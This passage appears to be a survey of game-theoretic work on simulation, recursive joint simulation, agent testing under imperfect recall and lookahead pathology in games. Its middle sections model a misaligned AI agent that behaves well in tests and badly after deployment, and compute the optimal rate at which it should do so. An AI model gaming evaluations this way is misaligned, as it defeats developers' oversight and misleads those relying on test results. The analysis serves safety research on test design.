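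Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it steals whenever it reaches that depth. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must then reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the definition of t. So no equilibrium of such programs gives the pirates full cooperation, although Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees a fully cooperative equilibrium for programs that compare source code.

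Cooper and colleagues also characterise almost exactly which payoffs their own programs can reach without shared randomness. Roughly, an agreement is stable if no player can gain by deviating with some probability q when each of the others independently switches to a punishment with the same probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who defects with a small probability gains 2 when the other cooperates and loses 3 when the other punishes, so cooperation is stable. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 7 instead of 5, the gain would be 4 and these programs could not sustain cooperation.

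In a trust game from the same paper, P1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to P2, which doubles it. P2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If P2 keeps everything with a small probability q, it gains $4 when P1 sends the money and loses $2 when P1 doesn't. The agreement to send and return the money therefore fails the test. But P1 can make it stable by simulating P2's program twice and sending the money only if the program returns it both times. P2's average payoff is then

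(1 − q)²(2 + 4q)

which is highest at q = 0. With a single simulation, the first factor would be 1 − q, and P2 could raise its payoff from $2 to $2.25 by keeping the money a quarter of the time.

This only works because P2's program returns the money without simulating anything, so P1 can run it any number of times. Exactly which payoffs simulation can reach without shared randomness is still an open question in general, but the answer is known for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. In these games, it doesn't matter whether punishments coincide, and the programs of Cooper and colleagues can reach every combination of payoffs that independent strategies could produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff.

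### Watching a joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game between two AI agents in which a shared device runs the simulation. The device has both agents' source code. Before the agents act, it simulates their interaction and shows both of them the result.

A single simulation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are in the real game, where their choice can no longer influence the other agent's, so both defect. To remove this certainty, Kovarik and colleagues let the simulated agents use the simulation device too. Each time an agent tries to start a simulation, the device runs it with probability p. If the simulation does not run, the agents at that level must act immediately. The agents one level up see what they did and then act, and this continues until the real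 agents have seen every level below them. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

An agent who has watched some simulations knows how many levels are below it but not how many are above. The probability that it is n levels below reality is pⁿ(1 − p), so it is real with probability 1 − p. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should form beliefs about its own location in such cases, but Kovarik and colleagues show that all but one of the main methods they consider agree here. The exception gives odd results even in ordinary repeated games.

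Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, which leads to a payoff of 1. Cooperating gives 3, so the agent cooperates if

5(1 − p) + p ≤ 3

which holds when p is at least 1/2. If the device refuses only 1 per cent of the time, an agent who defects can expect just 1.04.

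In the trust game between Alice and Bobble, Bobble's assistant gains by stealing only if it is real and not simulated. If p is the probability that it is simulated, stealing gives it 150(1 − p) on average, compared with 25 for cooperating, so p must be at least 5/6 to make stealing no better than cooperating. Alice had to simulate at the same rate when she was paying for it. But the device runs whether or not Alice would choose to use it, so Bobble no longer has to defect occasionally to give her a reason to simulate. If the device is free, each side gets the full 25.

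Kovarik and colleagues prove that a game with this device is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round's payoff counts p times as much as the previous round's. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The probability that exactly k simulations precede the real decision is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of round k + 1 in the repeated game. Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games, so the games have the same equilibria. Cooper and colleagues describe their shared-randomness programs as, very roughly, a version of this device without a central operator.

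### What the equivalence predicts

The theory of repeated games now applies directly. If p is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium with joint simulation for any payoffs that the table's cells can produce on average and that give each player more than their minimax payoff. In a two-player game, linear programming can quickly check whether proposed payoffs meet both conditions.

This makes it easy to identify the possible outcomes, but gives little indication of which one the players will reach. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One agent can also extort the other, for example by demanding that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. With p = 0.99, this gives the two agents payoffs of about 3.2 and 2.7. In some games, joint simulation allows equilibria that are worse for both players than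 any in the base game.

Kovarik and colleagues nevertheless expect that joint simulation would usually make everyone better off, because players must hand their decisions over to agents that the device can simulate, and they would agree to this only if they expected to gain. The argument is reasonable when the players can discuss in advance how their agents will behave. But someone who accepts the device hoping for a fair split may still end up with the 2.7.

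It also remains hard to decide whether joint simulation helps under the usual standard, which requires beating every equilibrium of the base game. In the game that Conitzer and Sandholm build from a logical formula, the players can get 1 each in equilibrium if some assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise they get nothing. With joint simulation and p of at least 1/2, they can always get 1 each by naming the same literal and opting out if anyone deviates, but no outcome gives both players more. Joint simulation therefore helps exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so deciding whether it helps is co-NP-hard.

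A known limit on simulation depth can also remove the benefit. Suppose the device runs each simulation with probability 0.8 but never goes more than three levels deep. Agents who have seen three levels know they are real, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who have seen two know that any agents above them will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest. An uncertain limit avoids this problem. In some games with several equilibria, cooperation is possible even with a known limit, because the players can reward good behaviour by playing a better equilibrium at the end.

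The most demanding assumption is that the agents cannot tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is realistic for simple tasks. For example, two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate. The program's only input is a list of amounts from the simulations below it, so it has no other evidence of whether it is being simulated. But if the programs had to send the money from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems.

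### Testing an agent before deployment

Developers face the same problem when they test an AI agent in a simulated environment and deploy it only if it behaves well. An agent that recognises the test can pass it and then behave differently. The 2015 Volkswagen scandal revealed that the company's diesel cars had passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that test results will remain informative only if developers account for the possibility that AI systems understand their situation and reason strategically.

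In the formal model, the agent faces the same decision once in each test and again after deployment, and it cannot tell these occasions apart. Game theorists say that an agent who forgets information it once had has *imperfect recall*. This agent also forgets whether it has faced the decision before, which they call *absentmindedness*. Its strategy is therefore a single probability x of behaving well, which applies on each occasion.

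Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give a small example. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 4/5. An agent that fails a test gets nothing. Its expected payoff is

(10 − 9x)(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)

where the first factor is its average payoff after deployment and the second is its chance of getting that far. The best choice is x ≈ 0.55, which gives the agent 2.43. It would get 2 by always behaving badly and 1 by always behaving well.

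The tests *screen* the agent, so it is deployed only 48 per cent of the time. They also *discipline* it, because once deployed it behaves well 55 per cent of the time, and without the tests it would never behave well. Overall, the agent is deployed and then behaves badly 22 per cent of the time. An agent that prefers to behave well passes every test.

If the number of tests n is fixed, the agent maximises xⁿ(10 − 9x), where x is the probability that it behaves well. It therefore behaves well with probability 10n/(9(n + 1)), or always if this is more than 1.

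| Tests | Behaves well | Passes every test | Reaches deployment and behaves badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| 4 | 89% | 62% | 7% |
| 8 | 99% | 91% | 1% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With nine tests, the agent always behaves well. Behaving badly once would raise its payoff by 9 if that occasion was real, but lower it by 1 if it was any of the nine tests. If behaving badly is worth β and behaving well is worth γ, the agent always behaves well when there are at least β/γ − 1 tests.

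In this example, running many tests makes misaligned agents behave so well that the tests no longer screen them out. A tester who runs nine tests deploys every misaligned agent, and each one will behave badly as soon as it can tell that it is no longer being tested. If the agent gains nothing from behaving well, the tests still screen out some misaligned agents. With n tests, such an agent behaves badly on average once in n + 1 occasions, and its chance of passing every test falls towards 37 per cent as n grows.

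*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this kind of testing as a game between the agent and a principal who cannot restrict the agent's options or punish it. With enough tests, a principal who can commit to a testing procedure can screen or discipline the agent arbitrarily well. Screening still works if the principal cannot commit, or if the agent sees clues that partly reveal whether the task is real.

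If tests take resources, a principal who could not commit to testing would stop testing an agent that always behaved well, just as Alice would stop simulating a Bobble that always cooperated. Chen and colleagues also find that, without commitment, testing helps only if the agent has imperfect recall. If there were nine tests, an agent that remembered passing all nine would know that the next decision was real. A principal who can commit can also keep the agent uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random.

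### Calculating what a tested agent will do

With a single scenario and two actions, a computer can quickly predict a rational agent's behaviour by finding the highest point of a curve. But developers usually test an agent in many scenarios. An agent may behave well in one scenario so that it can behave badly in another after deployment, so predicting its behaviour requires analysing the scenarios together.

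In general, the agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to its actions, and any problem of maximising a polynomial over such probabilities corresponds to a decision problem with imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the best strategy is NP-hard. It is NP-complete even to distinguish problems in which some strategy achieves a given payoff from those in which every strategy falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. Allowing small errors makes it possible to find good equilibria in two-player games in quasi-polynomial time, but it brings no similar speed-up here, even though only one player makes decisions.

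Researchers therefore often settle for a weaker solution called a *CDT equilibrium*, after causal decision theory. In a CDT equilibrium, the agent cannot gain by changing its action on one occasion if it sticks to its strategy on all the others. The best strategy meets this condition, but others may too. In the example with up to two tests, always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium. If the agent behaved well just once, it would gain 1.6 on average by passing the first test but lose 1.8 by giving up its chance to behave badly after deployment. It would have to behave well much more often to benefit, so a method that considers only small changes may never reach a better strategy.

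Approximate CDT equilibria are much easier to find, and the time needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. To compare methods, Tewolde and colleagues built 61 decision problems, 20 of which involve testing an agent in simulation. The others either involve searching for suitable candidates while forgetting unsuitable ones to protect privacy, or have random structures and payoffs. The testing problems have decision trees with 245 to about 4 million nodes and can include several scenarios and several rounds after deployment.

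They compared three kinds of method. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best strategy and proves that no other is better. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Regret matching is well known from poker programs, but researchers had rarely used it for problems of this kind.

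Gurobi finished only the eight smallest testing problems within the four-hour limit. It took an hour and 42 minutes on one with about 34,000 nodes, while regret matching reached the same payoff in under three seconds. On the largest testing problem, the fastest version of regret matching took seven minutes and basic gradient descent took 45. On each testing problem, the faster methods all reached the same payoff, which was the best possible in the eight cases Gurobi solved.

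These results suggest that one can often predict a tested agent's behaviour in practice, despite the worst-case hardness. But this is not guaranteed, since nobody has confirmed the best payoff for the 12 larger testing problems. On a random problem with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy worth 0.53, while the faster methods typically reached about 0.50. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which all the faster methods are very likely to settle on a strategy far from the best.

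The benchmark problems also fix the tester's behaviour in advance. This suits a developer who has committed to a testing procedure and wants to know how a misaligned agent would respond. If the tester can also adapt to the agent, the problem becomes a two-player game again, and predicting the outcome requires finding an equilibrium rather than the agent's best strategy.

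## Limited lookahead in sequential games

Chess players usually cannot run a copy of their opponent, so they predict the opponent's play by looking a few moves ahead, assuming how the opponent will reply, and judging the positions they reach. Looking further ahead takes more time, and, as with simulation, whether it improves the decision depends on the game.

The reasons are different, however. In the simulation games, P1 always predicted correctly but could still lose because P2 behaved differently when simulation was possible. A player with limited lookahead can choose badly even if the opponent ignores the lookahead, because the player may misjudge the positions where the search stops or wrongly predict the opponent's replies.

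### Minimax search with an unreliable evaluation

*Minimax* search applies to two-player games in which nothing is hidden or left to chance and one player's win is the other's loss. It works backwards from the end of the game. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent.

Chess is too large to search to the end, so programs stop at a fixed depth and apply an *evaluation function*, a quick estimate of who is winning. They then work backwards as if the estimates were correct. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that with an exact evaluation, looking one move ahead would be enough to play perfectly. Deeper search can help only because evaluations are approximate, and even then it isn't guaranteed to.

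Deeper search has almost always made chess and draughts programs stronger. But in the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently discovered infinitely many games in which searching deeper consistently leads to worse decisions. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) traces this pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, to one kind of position. Suppose every position has two moves, and a direct evaluation misjudges each position independently with probability e. The probability of error when looking one move ahead then depends on the position.

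- If both moves win, the search is wrong only if the evaluation misjudges both resulting positions, which has probability e².
- If one move wins and the other loses, the search is wrong if the evaluation misjudges the winning move but not the losing one, which has probability e(1 − e).
- If both moves lose, a single misjudgement makes the position look won, so the probability of error is 1 − (1 − e)².

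For e = 0.1, these probabilities are 1, 9 and 19 per cent. Searching therefore increases the error only in lost positions, where the evaluation often overrates the move that looks best. Any game that either player can win contains lost positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues expect every interesting game to have some pathological positions.

The errors can build up as the search gets deeper. Consider a constructed game in which every won position has exactly one winning move. Let W_d and L_d be the probabilities that a search of d moves misjudges a won position and a lost one. Both equal e when d = 0, and the formulas above give

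W_{d+1} = L_d(1 − W_d)

L_{d+1} = 1 − (1 − W_d)²

Suppose a player in a won position compares the two moves and tosses a coin if they look equally good. If the player searches d moves beyond each one, they pick the losing move with probability (W_d + L_d)/2. The table shows the results for e = 0.1.

| Moves searched ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the losing move | 10% | 14% | 17% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 36% | 41% |

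The eight-move search evaluates 256 positions and does only slightly better than choosing at random. The player would do best to look one move ahead, unless the search could reach the end of the game, where the outcome is known and doesn't have to be estimated.

This depends on the winning player having only one good move. If both moves won in every won position, a two-move search of a lost position would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a direct evaluation.

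Zuckerman and colleagues use the formulas to decide where to stop searching. Their algorithm estimates the error at each position and uses the direct evaluation wherever that is more reliable than the search. In the constructed game, a two-move search misjudges a won position 17.29 per cent of the time. On the same small tree, their algorithm reduces the error to 9.1 per cent.

They also tested the algorithm on a game invented by Judea Pearl, in which two players take turns splitting a board of zeros and ones and discarding half of it. The last remaining square determines the winner. In 5,000 random games of 11 turns, with an evaluation that was wrong 20 per cent of the time, minimax was pathological. At a depth of seven moves, the new algorithm made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax. Minimax was still pathological with a more realistic evaluation, based on the share of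 winning squares left on the board, and lost about 10 per cent of its accuracy when it searched three moves deeper.

The algorithm needs a good estimate of the error rate, and its formulas assume that errors are independent. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge that if an evaluation function misjudges one position, it is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it too.

### Conditions for pathology

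Pearl's game is pathological when the squares are filled independently at random. Nau's version gives every move a value of 1 or −1 and adds up the values along the path to each final square. The square is a win for one player if the sum is positive and for the other if it isn't. Squares that are close together in the game tree share most of their path, so they usually have the same winner, and minimax is not pathological in this version.

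This property is called *local similarity*, and it is one of three factors that researchers have identified. Another is the *branching factor*, the number of moves available in each position. Nau proved in 1983 that pathology occurs in every game tree with a high enough constant branching factor, provided the evaluation function has certain properties. With more moves to choose from, the search is more likely to find one that the evaluation overrates.

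The third factor is *granularity*, the number of different values the evaluation function can return. A coarse evaluation often gives every move the same value, so the search has no basis for choosing. Early comparisons by Pearl, and by Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, suggested that a finer evaluation did not prevent pathology, but in later simulations it made deeper search much more accurate. Mitja Luštrek and colleagues then showed that the granularity needed to avoid pathology increases with the branching factor, so an evaluation that is fine enough for one game may be too coarse for another.

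Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied the three factors together. They divided the share of correct decisions at one search depth by the share one move deeper, so a ratio above 1 means the extra move of lookahead made decisions worse. In artificial game trees, this pathology was more likely and more severe with a higher branching factor, lower similarity and a coarser evaluation. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* also varied all three factors and found the same pattern.

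Nau and colleagues then looked at real games. In two chess endgames, deeper search improved decisions overall, but between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological, meaning that deeper search made decisions worse. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player, 19.7 per cent of positions were pathological. The African game of kalah, in which players move seeds around a board of pits, was pathological throughout when the branching factor was high enough. They concluded that pathology was more common than researchers had thought.

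The kalah result needs some caution because the experiment changed the rules. It fixed the length of the game, removed extra turns and let players choose an empty pit so that the number of moves was always the same. The chess results are closer to normal play, and pathology affected only a minority of positions in them.

The structure of a game can also prevent pathology. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluation functions. The program was pathological when the evaluation recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels. Pearl had similarly suggested that chess is mostly unaffected because some moves end the game abruptly, so even a short search finds some positions whose value is certain.

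Evaluation errors do not always lead to worse decisions. In a study of the chess endgame of king and rook against king, Aleksander Sadikov and colleagues found that deeper search could improve the choice of move even while making the estimated values less accurate. The evaluation had a similar bias in all the positions where the search stopped, so the moves stayed in roughly the right order.

Many newer programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising moves repeatedly instead of searching every move to the same depth. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) finds that the most popular version of this method can also make worse decisions with more search effort, at least in some artificial games.

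### Looking ahead when information is hidden

In poker, a player does not know exactly which position the game has reached, because the other player's cards are hidden. Better evaluation alone cannot solve this problem. Brown, Sandholm and Amos point out in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that positions in such games have no well-defined values.

Suppose P1 chooses rock, paper or scissors, and P2 then chooses without seeing P1's move. In equilibrium, P2 plays each move a third of the time, so every move by P1 leads to a position worth zero. A search that stops after P1's move and uses these values rates always playing rock as equal to any other strategy, although P2 could then win every time by playing paper.

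In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) study a rational player who faces an opponent with limited lookahead. The limited player evaluates positions k moves ahead and chooses the action with the best expected value. She correctly anticipates the rational player's strategy for those k moves, as if she had simulated him. After that, she relies on her evaluation function, which the rational player knows.

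Kroer and Sandholm study how hard it is to find either a Nash equilibrium or the best strategy for the rational player to commit to. The difficulty depends on whether the limited-lookahead player always knows the exact position, how far she looks ahead and how she breaks ties.

| Knows the exact position | Lookahead | Breaks ties | Nash equilibrium | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | By a fixed rule, or against the rational player | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
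| Yes | 1 | For the rational player | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Yes | 2 or more | Any way | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |
| No | 1 or more | Any way | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |

If the limited-lookahead player knows the position and looks only one move ahead, the rational player's plans don't affect which actions look best to her. One can therefore work out her preferred actions first and then find the rational player's best response. If she looks two moves ahead, her choice depends on how she expects him to reply. He can then steer her by planning his replies, but finding the best plan is hard.

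Surprisingly, the problem is harder with a friendly opponent than with a hostile one. The proof uses logical formulas with three literals per clause. Chance picks a clause, and the limited player, who is indifferent, names one of its literals. The rational player then declares that literal's variable true or false without knowing which clause chance picked, and gets 1 if the declaration satisfies the clause. If the limited player always names the most helpful literal, the rational player's best expected payoff is the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than 7/8 of that payoff. If the limited player instead names the least helpful literal, the game is zero-sum and can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

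These theorems are about finding good strategies. They do not show that it is hard to decide whether more lookahead would help the limited player, so they are not a counterpart to the hardness theorems for simulation. Kroer and Sandholm studied the effect of lookahead separately, in experiments on two small poker games.

The experiments used Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, and a game called KJ, which has two kings, two jacks and two rounds of betting. They measured how much the rational player could win by committing to the best strategy against an opponent who looked one or two moves ahead. The opponent valued each position at its expected value in some equilibrium, plus random noise.

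In Kuhn poker, a limited player who moved second and looked one move ahead could lose more than in equilibrium, even without noise. Looking two moves ahead removed this extra loss. With either lookahead, she lost more as the noise increased.

The results for KJ differ between versions of *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*. In the 2015 conference version, looking two moves ahead was worse for the limited player than looking one move ahead when each position had independent noise. Kroer and Sandholm described this as the first known lookahead pathology in a game with hidden information. It did not occur with a second kind of noise, which left final outcomes exact and made the evaluation more accurate towards the end of the game. A March 2020 revision drops the claim of a pathology and finds that, at low noise, looking one move ahead is worse than looking two moves ahead. The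 poker experiments are therefore weak evidence that deeper lookahead does harm.

The theoretical case is stronger. Kroer and Sandholm show that a limited player can do badly even if her evaluation is the exact expected value of each position in an equilibrium. In a version of their example with numbers, the rational player moves first and can either end the game, winning 1 from the limited player, or continue. If he continues, she can end the game with no payment or let him choose between paying her 100 and taking 100 from her.

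In one Nash equilibrium, the first player ends the game at once, the second player would stop if he didn't, and he would pay her 100 if she let him choose. Paying her would be absurd, but planning to do so doesn't lower his payoff because the game never gets that far. An evaluation based on this equilibrium therefore values letting him choose at 100 for her. If he continues and she uses this evaluation to look one move ahead, she lets him choose and loses 100.

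Looking two moves ahead would save her, because she would see what he was about to do. But Kroer and Sandholm show how to build a similar trap for any finite lookahead. Deeper lookahead can also draw a player into such a trap. Suppose this game is part of a larger one, and she must decide earlier whether to head for it. A search that stops where she can still end the game without payment values this part at 0, while a search one move longer reaches the misleading value of 100.

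The harm in this example is more like what happens to a simulator than minimax errors are, because the rational player exploits how she predicts him. Unlike a simulator, she is misled by a false value.

Brown and colleagues protect the searching player by letting the opponent choose, where the search stops, among several strategies for the rest of the game. In the rock-paper-scissors example, P2 could choose to always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. P1 then does best by mixing the three moves evenly. According to Kroer and Sandholm, this approach was the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to play multiplayer no-limit Texas hold'em at a superhuman level.

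Without such protection, each extra move of lookahead can add another guess about the opponent. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program that plays Pokémon. For each turn it looks ahead, the program has to make assumptions about the opponent's decision, the hidden properties of their Pokémon and the outcome of random events. Its developers concluded that the program needed some lookahead but played worse when it looked too far ahead. This is their own diagnosis of one program, but it illustrates how a wrong model of the opponent can outweigh the benefit of a longer search.

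### Many players who look ahead

*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012), by Vahab Mirrokni, Nithum Thain and Adrian Vetta, examines whether a group does better when every player looks ahead. In its model, each player predicts several levels of reactions to each possible move and chooses the move with the best future payoff. The results cover a few kinds of game. One difficulty is that an equilibrium, or stable outcome, may not exist when everyone looks two moves ahead, even if each player only has to choose one resource from a common list.

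*The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) studies congestion games in which players choose one after another. In a *congestion game*, players choose resources such as roads, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. A player with lookahead k considers their own choice and those of the next k − 1 players, and ignores everyone after that. With k = 1, players take the option with the lowest cost at the time. With k equal to the number of players, they anticipate every later choice.

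Full lookahead can lead to odd choices when there are ties. Suppose two people are travelling to the same place. The metro takes 6 minutes. They can also take the only bike, which takes 3 minutes for one person or 5 for two, and then walk either a short route (1 minute) or a long one (2 minutes). If the first traveller takes the bike and the short route, the second is indifferent between sharing the bike and taking the metro, since both take 6 minutes. Suppose the second would then share the bike, but would take the metro if the first chose the long route. The first traveller therefore chooses the long route and arrives in 5 minutes instead of 6. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because with the second traveller on the metro, the first could switch to the short route and arrive in 4 minutes.

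Groenland and Schäfer consider travellers with the same start and destination on *extension-parallel* networks, which are built from single roads by placing networks side by side or adding one road at the end of a network. If there are no ties, the possible outcomes for every k are exactly the Nash equilibria, so the total cost is the same however far the players look ahead.

Lookahead can still change which players do worse. Suppose four drivers choose in turn between two roads. The first road takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and the second takes half a minute longer than the first would with the same number of drivers. Two drivers end up on each road, taking 2 minutes on the first and 2.5 on the second. If each driver considers two drivers, including themselves, the first driver takes the faster road. If each considers three, the first driver takes the slower road, expecting to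 have it to themselves for 1.5 minutes, but the fourth driver joins them and the trip takes 2.5. If each considers all four, the first driver again takes the faster road. Groenland and Schäfer prove that full lookahead always gives the first player the shortest travel time in networks of this kind, but increasing lookahead without making it complete may leave that player worse off.

The result does not extend to all *series-parallel* networks, in which one can also join whole networks end to end. Groenland and Schäfer give an example with three players in which no lookahead and full lookahead never produce the same outcome. The total cost is 15.5 either way, but full lookahead reduces the first player's cost from 4.1 to 3.1 and raises another player's. For players without lookahead, they show that the total cost on a series-parallel network is at most 4/3 of the minimum if the cost of each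 road is a constant plus an amount proportional to its number of users.

In *cost-sharing games*, by contrast, a resource becomes cheaper for each user as more players choose it. If all players have the same options and there are no ties, they all choose the resource that would be cheapest per player if k players shared it. More lookahead can then increase the total cost. Suppose ten players choose between a resource whose total cost of 10 is split evenly among its users and one that costs 11 for a single user but 2 each when shared. Players without lookahead (k = 1) all choose the first, because 10 is less than 11, and pay 1 each. When k is between 2 and 4, the second looks cheaper, so they all choose it and pay 2 each. Groenland and Schäfer say that the outcome is worse for every k between 1 and the number of players, but with these costs, players choose the first resource again when k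 is 6 or more.

Looking further ahead never raises the total cost if every resource has a fixed cost that its users share, plus a constant charge for each user. Suppose the ten players choose between the resource that costs 10 in total and one that costs each user 3. Players who consider at most three people expect to pay at least 3.33 each for the first resource, so they choose the second and pay 30 in total. Players who consider four or more choose the first and pay 10. A short lookahead makes players overestimate their share of the fixed cost, and looking further ahead corrects the mistake.

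Limited lookahead also makes outcomes easier to compute. Finding the outcome of full lookahead in a congestion game is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. For any fixed k, working backwards through the next k choices takes only polynomial time.
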